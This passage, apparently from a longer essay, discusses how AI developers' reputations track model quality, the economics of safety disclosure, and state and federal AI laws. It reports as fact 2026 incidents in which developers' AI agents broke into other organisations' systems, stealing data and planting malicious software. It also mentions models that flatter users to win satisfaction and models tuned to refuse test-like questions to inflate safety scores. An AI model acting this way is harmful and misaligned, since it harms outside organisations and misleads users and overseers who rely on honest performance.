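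Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. Half were told that an American company had made it and half that a Chinese company had, but everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. Before the conversation, people who expected a Chinese chatbot had less trust in its honesty and good intentions but thought it just as competent. The label had no measurable effect on how much the chatbot changed their minds. Both companies were invented, so neither had a record on which people could base their trust.

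Labels can matter more when people judge the quality of a text directly. *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from the Russian university HSE, describes a study in which people compared human and AI answers to real questions, some from the programming site Stack Overflow. They tended to prefer the AI answers when they didn't know who had written them, but their preferences shifted once they knew. The study shows that a label can change how people judge the same text, but not whether the labels "OpenAI" and "Meta" would have different effects.

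Expectations may work similarly within one company's range of models. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites research in which people who believed they were using an adaptive AI system expected better performance. It notes that companies give their models names such as "pro" and "mini", and predicts that users will be less satisfied with a model presented as weaker, even if the technology is the same. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues more broadly that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance.

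Researchers have tested the effect of real developers' names mainly on AI judges, which companies often use to grade other models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's work with true, false or no names attached. False names shifted the scores most. The highest score in one arrangement of false names was 60.7 per cent, which Gemini gave to ChatGPT's work labelled as Claude's.

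*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that showing names had a much smaller effect when eight AI judges ranked answers in a medical evaluation. The judges placed their own model's answers 1.24 places too high on average when names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this by only 0.09. Most of the favouritism therefore didn't depend on names. The most likely explanation is that judges prefer their own style, formatting or way of reasoning. The two studies used different judges and tasks, which may explain why names mattered much more in the first. Neither study shows how people would behave.

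Hiding a model's name keeps people's expectations of the company from influencing their votes, but an answer's length, layout and tone can still win votes without making it better. This is how Meta's chatty version of Maverick did so well on LMArena, where voters don't see the models' names. People can also learn to recognise a model's style, and then the test is no longer blind.

Named and blind ratings can differ for good reason. If a buyer wants to know how a company will respond when someone finds a security hole in its model, the company's record is useful evidence, and hiding the name takes that evidence away. If she only wants to know how well two programs run, and they run equally well, she has no good reason to prefer the one from the more famous company. Blind tests are best for qualities that people can judge from the answer itself.

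### How reputation comes apart from quality

Some changes in reputation have little to do with the product. Axios reports that OpenAI's score in the Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. Both groups can use the same ChatGPT. The Harris Poll says that people's opinions of AI companies now depend less on capability than on political and economic questions, such as who benefits from the technology. ChatGPT's net trust also varies between countries, from 80 in Nigeria to 3 in Canada. How well it handles local languages can't explain much of that difference, since Canadians mostly use it in English or French.

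Reputation also lags behind model quality. Suppose that each quarter a developer's reputation moves a fifth of the way toward the current quality of its models. If the models improve by the same amount every quarter, the lag settles at five quarters. The lag does not affect rankings if every developer improves at the same rate, but it misleads people when one developer overtakes another, because the old leader keeps the better reputation for some time.

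Polls provide weak evidence that a developer's reputation can stay the same while its models improve. OpenAI ranked 68th in the Harris ranking in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), and again in 2026, although its models had improved a great deal. But its rivals' models had improved too, and Harris had changed both the list of companies and its scoring formula.

People's opinions of a company's older products can also affect how they see its new ones. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) found that people trusted companies known mainly for social media, such as Meta, less than they trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Laughlin reports that Meta AI is the only leading AI brand on which most people who don't use AI have an opinion, probably because they know Facebook. Google seems to benefit from its search engine's reputation. In Japan, Google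 Search is the most trusted brand that Morning Consult tracks, and Laughlin thinks this has helped Gemini rise quickly there. But a search engine's record is weak evidence about a chatbot, and even weaker evidence about whether the chatbot would help someone build a weapon.

A company can have different reputations under different names. In the United States, ChatGPT has a net trust of 18, twice that of its developer, OpenAI. When one name covers several models, a user may form her opinion of the company from its cheapest model and apply it to the most powerful, or vice versa.

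People may also assume that a company with impressive technology is careful with it. The Harris score makes this hard to detect because it combines trust with business success. In the 2024 poll, people did separate the two to some extent, ranking the chipmaker Nvidia first overall and first for vision and growth, but eighth for trust. Eighth out of 100 is still very high, and the poll can't show how much of that trust came from Nvidia's success.

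A developer can deliberately widen the gap by improving whatever people measure. It can tune a model to do well in a public ranking or to please its users. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that models which tell people what they want to hear get better satisfaction scores while becoming less reliable. User satisfaction affects reputation more directly than a benchmark does, because satisfied users recommend the product.

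A company can also earn a reputation for caution by talking about danger, whatever it does in practice. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause development, but only if their competitors stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

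A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until the conditions are met, though it may still be sincere, because a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions is better evidence, since the company lost the contract. Even so, the institute's reviewers criticised its other military work, and the refusal is little evidence of how well it tests its models or supervises its agents. The index also gives credit to companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so it can reward statements as well as actions.

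### Where reputation keeps up

Reputation should follow quality most closely when people use a product often, see the results quickly and can easily try an alternative. Programming with AI meets all three conditions, so even expensive advertising will not persuade programmers for long that the worse of two models is better.

Fame seems to count for less when people compare models directly. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* reports a 2025 ranking in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in almost every category. But ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot in February 2026. According to The Next Web, a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults that month found that 44 per cent had used ChatGPT and 24 per cent had used Gemini.

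Gemini's net trust in the United States then rose by six points in the year to April 2026, while net trust fell for seven of the ten leading AI brands. This is consistent with reputation following quality after a delay. But Google was also exposing more people to Gemini through its other products, and the poll can't separate the two effects.

In the same 2025 ranking, xAI's Grok-3 came first for trust, ethics and safety. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a D that winter and an F the following summer. The ranking compared models, whereas the reviewers graded companies' practices. People who chat with a model can tell whether it is polite and admits uncertainty, but not whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities or would notice if it escaped. Regular use therefore doesn't bring their opinions closer to the reviewers'.

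More use doesn't guarantee more trust. The share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, but average net trust in AI brands has fallen since October 2025, from 12.1 to 8.5. Laughlin links the fall to news about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. Futurum Group found that 54 per cent of people who use AI daily at work were worried about it, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use it. Using AI may have reassured the daily users, or less worried people may have been quicker to start using it.

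### The 2026 break-ins as a test of safety reputation

In the summer of 2026, several developers reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three that it found in its own records. Freedman and Hadfield write that Anthropic's models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another, and that Meta later disclosed an incident of its own.

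Anthropic and OpenAI had just received the two highest scores in the AI Safety Index. The reviewers based those scores on evidence up to 3 June, before any of these disclosures. The incidents suggest that good published procedures don't prevent serious failures, but they don't show that the ranking was wrong, because nobody knows how many similar incidents happened at lower-ranked companies.

A fair comparison would also need to account for how much each company uses its agents. If one developer has two incidents in 10 million runs and another has one in a million, the second has fewer incidents but five times the incident rate. Developers don't publish these totals in a comparable form, and those with the most capable agents probably give their agents the most opportunities to do damage.

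How hard a developer looks for incidents makes an even bigger difference to how many it reports. Suppose 20 of 100 careful developers have an incident in a given year, and 80 per cent of those 20 find and report it. Suppose also that 60 of 100 careless developers have one, but only 10 per cent of those 60 find and report it. The public hears of 16 incidents at the careful developers and 6 at the careless ones, although the careless developers had three times as many. Someone who judged developers by the number of reported incidents would trust the careless group more.

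With these figures, a disclosure should slightly improve a reader's opinion of a developer, since it is more than twice as likely to come from a careful company. But if half the careless companies with an incident reported it, the public would hear of 30 incidents at careless companies and still only 16 at careful ones, and a disclosure would be a bad sign. The right response depends on how much companies differ in looking for incidents and reporting them, which outsiders can't see.

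Silence is even harder to interpret. In the first example, 84 of the careful developers and 94 of the careless ones report nothing, so a clean record is hardly any evidence of safety. It may still help a developer commercially. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a company documenting its weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a guide to them, a risk that a rival avoids by saying little.

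Incidents that outsiders discover are more useful for comparing companies, because they don't depend on how hard the developer looked. Hugging Face's own staff, for example, noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. With enough cases, investigators could estimate how many incidents were missed. If a developer finds 8 incidents, outsiders find 5, and 4 are on both lists, the developer has found four fifths of the incidents the outsiders know about. If that rate holds generally, there were about 10 in total, including one that nobody has found. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and its estimate is too low if both miss the best-hidden break-ins. So far there are far too few public cases to try it.

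Users also have to decide how relevant an incident inside a company is to the product they use. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for the public version of ChatGPT, Tom's Guide reports, and Anthropic says that the behaviour it found is unlikely in ordinary use. Both claims come from the developers. If they are right, someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters faces little risk from the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face. The incident still matters to a regulator, who has to worry about what the company runs internally.

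The Harris, Morning Consult and Verasight polls all took place before these disclosures, so they can't show whether the public punished the companies that reported incidents. Later polls could, because Morning Consult asks the same question about each brand every month, and one could compare how trust changed in the companies that disclosed incidents and in those that didn't. If the companies that didn't disclose incidents did better, developers would have another reason not to look for them.

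## How disclosure changes what a name is worth

A developer that publishes bad news about its own model can lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. In theory the rival's advantage shouldn't last, because sensible customers would wonder what it was hiding. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both made this argument in 1981. Economists call the process unravelling, and where it works, buyers have little need to rely on a seller's reputation.

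### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose that product values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every seller can prove its product's value at no cost. Sellers may keep quiet, but they cannot lie. If they all keep quiet, buyers pay 1, the average value. Every seller whose product is worth more than 1 can then get a higher price by proving it. Once those sellers have done so, the remaining products are worth 0.5 on average, so sellers with products worth more than 0.5 have a reason to disclose as well. The average then falls to 0.25, and the process continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

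Akerlof's used-car market also collapses step by step, because owners of good cars cannot prove their cars' quality and withdraw. With disclosure, sellers can prove quality, and buyers end up knowing what every product is worth.

The argument depends on proof being free. If proof costs *c*, a seller discloses only when its product is worth more than 2*c*. With a cost of 0.2, a fifth of sellers stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5, half do. For an AI developer, the cost includes staff, computing time and any secrets the proof reveals.

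### When nobody knows who has tested

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. Outsiders often can't tell whether a silent developer failed a safety test or never ran one. Take the strong test from the earlier examples, which good systems pass 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent. Suppose that a share *t* of developers run it and publish only passes, and that *g* is the chance, before any test, that a system is good. The chance that a silent developer's system is good is then

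g(1 − 0.95t) / [g(1 − 0.95t) + (1 − g)(1 − 0.10t)].

| Share of developers that test | Unknown developer (*g* = 0.40) | Well-regarded developer (*g* = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| One in ten | 0.38 | 0.79 |

If every developer tests, buyers take silence to mean a failed test, and their confidence in even a well-regarded developer drops to 18 per cent. If only half of developers test, a well-regarded developer can say nothing and still keep a buyer who needs to be just over 50 per cent sure, while an unknown developer that says nothing loses that buyer. Part of the value of a good reputation is therefore that it lets a developer stay silent without losing such buyers.

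A public register of tests would make a developer's silence more informative, even if it left out the results. Medicine has similar registers, and since 2005 leading journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. But an AI register could backfire if testing stayed optional. If people know that an unknown developer has not tested, its reputation stays at 0.40, while one that registers a test and then doesn't publish the result falls to 0.04, so a developer that expected to fail would choose not to test.

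Buyers also have to notice what developers don't disclose. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or withhold it, and the other had to guess it. Players who knew the number tended to reveal it when it was good and withhold it when it was worse. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. AI customers seldom get such feedback about safety.

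### Whose reputation gains from compulsory results

Now suppose a law requires every developer to take the strong test and publish the result. The table shows how much a reader would trust each developer without a test, and how much they would trust it on average after the results are published.

| Developer | System | No test | After compulsory publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-regarded | Meets the standard | 0.80 | 0.93 |
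| Well-regarded | Falls short | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Unknown | Meets the standard | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Unknown | Falls short | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Disclosure most hurts well-regarded developers that don't deserve their reputation, and most helps unknown developers with good systems, which end up slightly more trusted than a famous company nobody has tested. A well-regarded developer with a good system gains only 0.13, which may not be worth the cost and the small risk of failing by chance, so even honest market leaders may be unenthusiastic about disclosure.

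### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues' experiment showed that people make poor use of AI systems even with full information, but its main aim was to find out how much partial disclosure helps. The 330 participants made ten decisions in each of three tasks, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15 per cent. A correct decision earned 30 coins.

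The experiment had seven conditions. In six of them, with 50 people each, the pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants saw either no information about quality or a label giving each system's accuracy in testing. The seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one for certain.

The accuracy label was deliberately imperfect. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons, in the way that a real model can do well on benchmarks and badly in use. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a high-accuracy label is good is

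(1 − λ)γ / [(1 − λ)γ + λβ],

where *λ* is the share of lemons, *γ* the chance that a good system has the label (here 1) and *β* the chance that a lemon has it (here 1/3). With six lemons in ten, this is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67.

| Lemons in ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance with a high-accuracy label | Extra correct answers in ten thanks to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
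| 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The middle row shows how a partial signal can change the right decision. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. With six lemons in the pool, a system picked at random would be right 45 per cent of the time, but one with a high-accuracy label would be right 65 per cent of the time. With nine lemons, even a labelled system would be right about 34 per cent of the time, so people would do better to ignore the AI.

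Participants who saw labels delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better systems. This benefit almost made up for a doubling of the lemons (low-quality systems) from three to six. With nine lemons, people kept delegating too much.

Full information raised earnings by about 91 coins per task compared with no information, equivalent to roughly three more correct answers in ten. Participants with full information still delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, liked to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

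The researchers decided what the labels showed, so the experiment tests how people read disclosure, not whether sellers volunteer it. A real developer with a low score would probably leave the label off. That would make no difference to buyers who treated a missing label as a low score, but the guessing game suggests that many buyers wouldn't treat it that way. The pool of systems also changed after every decision, so no system could build a reputation, and the study can't show whether a familiar name would have made people ignore the labels.

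### What developers choose to publish

Voluntary disclosure in AI has stopped well short of the full disclosure that unravelling would produce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company can earn points for publishing alarming results.

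Part of the fall came from a change in the test. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that year's edition was the first to change the indicators, and it set a higher bar for several. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Some stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

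The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before signing a contract, and a supplier that refuses to answer can lose the sale. This resembles the situation Grossman and Milgrom described. But companies that wrote their own reports for the index also scored higher, so some of the difference may reflect the effort they put in.

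Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. If unravelling worked, the public would assume the worst about both companies from their silence. But in the Morning Consult polling a few months later, most Americans had no opinion of xAI.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. This fits the calculation above, in which a company with a good name gains little from proving that it deserves that name. Rankings can also change quickly. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025.

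Most of the companies published evaluations of their main models, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from leaked answers, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

A developer can also make its model look better by publishing only its best benchmark results, just as it can by publishing only the best of several LMArena scores. If it ran 20 equally relevant benchmarks with independent random errors and published the best five results, their average would be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. Two equally good developers could each publish five benchmarks on which they lead. A reader who knew that a developer had run 20 would assume the other 15 results were worse, but developers don't have to reveal how many tests they ran.

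### Late and missing system cards

Google and OpenAI told the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Many people took this as a promise, and in 2025 both companies fell short of it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and how OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Some people argued that the promise did not require Google to publish its report on the day of release.

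For those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model and disliked the results, had tested it but was slow to write up the results, or hadn't tested it. By the reasoning above, Google's good reputation would have protected it from the worst interpretation, while a small company that did the same thing would have faced more suspicion.

A published system card can still leave a model's risk unclear. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biology tests for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the tests at all.

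Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Failing to publish one for a covered model may now be an offence as well as a broken promise. The law's threshold is based on the computing power used in training, so a developer can't avoid it by describing a large model as less than frontier.

The newer cards can also contain material that a company would rather not advertise, such as Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. But the developer still writes the card, and a reader can't easily tell a complete account from a selective one.

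### The price of candour

People who favour more disclosure often complain that the market punishes it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to legal risk in particular, because a danger that a company has documented but not fixed can damage it more than one it never acknowledged. A court may see the document as proof that the company knew. They add that outsiders have limited trust in voluntary disclosures anyway, since nobody has verified them.

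Suppose admitting a weakness earns a developer extra trust worth 1 unit, but adds a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit that costs 15 units. On balance, the developer expects to lose 0.5 units by being candid. A company with no weaknesses to admit doesn't face this loss, so the penalty falls on the developers whose disclosures would be most useful to the public.

A rule that makes every developer publish the same information removes part of the penalty for disclosure, because rivals can no longer look better by staying silent. It doesn't stop people from using the disclosures in court. Legislators could protect companies that report a problem promptly and fix it, but broad immunity would let a developer admit to a danger and then leave it in place.

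### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants provide some of the best-known evidence on the effects of disclosing hidden quality. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows, based on health inspection scores. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue increased by about 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

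They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent, which became the study's most famous result. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the 20 per cent figure is not good evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

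In a second study, *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie examined how much reputation had encouraged restaurants to be clean before disclosure. Belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to be clean, but franchised branches, which independent owners run under the chain's name, tended to free-ride on its reputation. A chain that owns all its branches bears all the damage they do to its name, whereas a franchisee bears only part of the damage it causes, as does an AI developer that shares its reputation with the rest of the industry.

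Independent restaurants had a stronger reputational incentive to maintain good hygiene in areas with more repeat customers. Grade cards still led to significant improvements in hygiene. Disclosure can therefore raise quality considerably even when reputation has already raised it.

A company that sells a product built on a famous developer's model is somewhat like the franchisee. It benefits from the developer's name but bears only part of the damage if it sets the model up carelessly. AI customers are also worse served than the diners in Los Angeles, who could read a single letter grade at the door. A public inspector decided that grade, whereas a developer writes its own system card.

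Grades can have side effects too. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in American healthcare changed what doctors and hospitals did, but also encouraged them to select patients by risk. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A developer judged on one published safety test could likewise make its model refuse anything resembling the test questions, which would raise the score without making the model much safer in other situations.

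### What the law makes public and who checks it

Legal rules on disclosure do two separate jobs. They can force a developer to publish something, and they can make somebody else check it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and a report for each new frontier model that includes how far they used outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state some chance of learning about a false statement. But it doesn't require an audit, so the public gets the developer's own account.

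New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. It creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. On 3 September 2026, sponsors of the three laws asked developers to agree on a slower pace of development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

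Two other California bills concerned those who evaluate AI systems. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state, publish a list of them and give the public a way to report misconduct. It would help a buyer identify an auditor, but not judge whether a model was safe. SB 813, introduced the same year, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. In its original form, a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence against some lawsuits. This would strongly encourage developers to seek certification, and just as strongly encourage them to look for a lenient certifier.

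Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies disclose more to officials than to the public. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only when needed to address the risks. They must also use independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applies to the models that pose the greatest risks.

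A confidential report can make a developer more careful, because officials can act on it, but it does not directly help a buyer compare two companies. Wan and colleagues found that the code's signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mainly about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it doesn't specify how the promised outside reviews should work.

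### When a company passes its own test

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from management research for ways a check can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, a company holds a certificate without meeting the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, it meets the criteria but they don't achieve their purpose. Gujarat's false pollution readings are an example of symbol-substance decoupling. A safety audit that only checks whether a developer followed its own policy risks means-ends decoupling, since a developer with an undemanding policy can pass easily.

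They also use the term Potemkin attributes for qualities that outsiders cannot discover without inside information, such as how extensively a company tested its system. Credence attributes, as they define them, show up as trends over many observations, which an organised third party can collect even if a single customer can't. Publishing more benchmark scores would help with credence attributes, but someone has to inspect the company's internal records to assess Potemkin attributes.

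Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors collect their own evidence, reassess companies regularly and make failure damaging to the company. Most of the evidence that certificates can work comes from standards such as ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Studies found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These correlations may arise partly because better-run companies seek certificates.

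### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would combine public disclosure with two kinds of outside check. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four others (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with a developer's size. The money thresholds apply to the previous three years.

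| Developer | Who is covered | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted version |
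| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess, on a continuing basis, whether the safeguards are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a required report three weeks late could cost up to $21 million. That would be a minor expense for the largest companies, but the fine would come with a public finding that the company broke the law, which could hurt its reputation more than the fine itself would.

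The annual audit checks only whether a large developer follows its framework. The government would set minimum requirements for the framework, limiting how weak it could be. For the largest companies, the licensed verifier must also judge whether the framework is good enough, and can see unredacted material at any time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

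The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore be more dangerous and still pass. Two honest verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much good a model will do, and a buyer would learn little about the model's safety from that disagreement.

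The bill gives verifiers more to lose by softening a report. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the important ones harder for readers to find.

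Developers would still hire and pay both the auditor and the verifier. The bill forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. Gujarat's experience suggests it would be safer to have somebody else assign them, at least where several qualified verifiers are available. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, expect independent verification to help an insurance market develop, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would then also use the verifiers' reports, and would lose money if those reports were too generous.

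A dispute over state laws has complicated the bill's progress. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and it targeted laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would therefore bear directly on the kind of research speed-up that METR studied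 at Anthropic.

*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the House in November and in January will take over the Energy and Commerce Committee, the main committee handling the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

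## How market concentration changes the reliance on reputation

A customer who reads an alarming disclosure can punish the developer only by switching to another. How easily she can switch depends partly on market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market's sales. A developer with few rivals can charge more, so it has more profit to lose if its reputation suffers. But its disappointed customers have fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to lose them.

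The honesty condition assumed that every customer who learns of a failure leaves. Let *φ* be the share of customers, weighted by what they spend, who really do leave. Honesty then pays if

**s ≤ δ·d·φ·m/(1 − δ),**

where *s* is still the saving from cutting quality, *d* the chance of discovery, *m* the margin and *δ* the discount factor. The table takes *δ* as 0.9 and *d* as 0.3.

| Market | *m* | *φ* | *φ·m* | Largest saving passed up |
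|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Few rivals, hard to leave | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Few rivals, easy to leave | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

If concentration doubles a developer's margin, its incentive to stay honest grows as long as *φ*, the share of customers who would leave, falls by less than half. If leaving becomes hard, the incentive halves. If most customers can still leave, perhaps because they already have an account with a rival, the incentive rises by half.

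A bigger developer may also save more by cutting corners, for instance if a safeguard costs money on every request. If *s* doubled from 1 to 2 along with the margin, even the developer whose customers can easily leave would have a limit of only 1.6 times the saving, compared with 2.2 times in the market with many rivals.

### Why rivals make the threat of leaving credible

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) shows how competition can keep a firm working hard after it has earned a good reputation. In the model, good firms choose between high and low effort, while inept firms always make low effort. Customers pay in advance and see only whether their own purchases turn out well, and a purchase can turn out badly even when the firm tried hard.

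Customers might be 99 per cent sure that a monopolist is good, where a good firm satisfies them 95 per cent of the time and an inept one 80 per cent. After one bad result, Bayes' rule lowers that 99 per cent to 96, and the chance that the next purchase goes well drops only from 94.9 to 94.4 per cent. Customers would pay almost as much as before, so the monopolist has little reason to keep trying.

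Competition removes this protection because customers compare firms. If a rival still has a probability of 0.99 and charges the same price, the firm at 0.96 is a slightly worse choice. In the simplest version of Hörner's model, customers leave after a single bad result, so a firm loses all its business after a failure that barely changes anyone's opinion of it. This gives firms a strong reason to try hard, but it also drives out good firms that were unlucky.

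Hörner found that competition disciplines a firm less if the firm can keep some of its disappointed customers by cutting its price. He also doubted that competition alone would make much difference where customers are poorly informed and firms have only limited and costly control over quality, as is broadly the case in AI safety.

Having more rivals doesn't always make a firm's promise of quality more credible, even when customers are well informed. In *Imperfect competition and commitment*, Bar-Isaac (2004) studied a firm whose customers all find out about low quality as soon as they have bought it. In one of his numerical examples, the firm can credibly promise high quality only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. A firm with fewer rivals still earns substantial profits after losing its reputation. If it has more, a good reputation earns it so little that the quick gain from cheating is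 worth more.

The range from 3 to 23 depends on the numbers Bar-Isaac chose, so it doesn't indicate the right number of AI developers. He also found cases in which a firm earns more after another competitor enters, because customers then believe the firm's promise. A dominant developer could gain in the same way by making it easier for customers to leave, for example by letting them take their chat histories and settings to a rival.

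### How concentrated the market is

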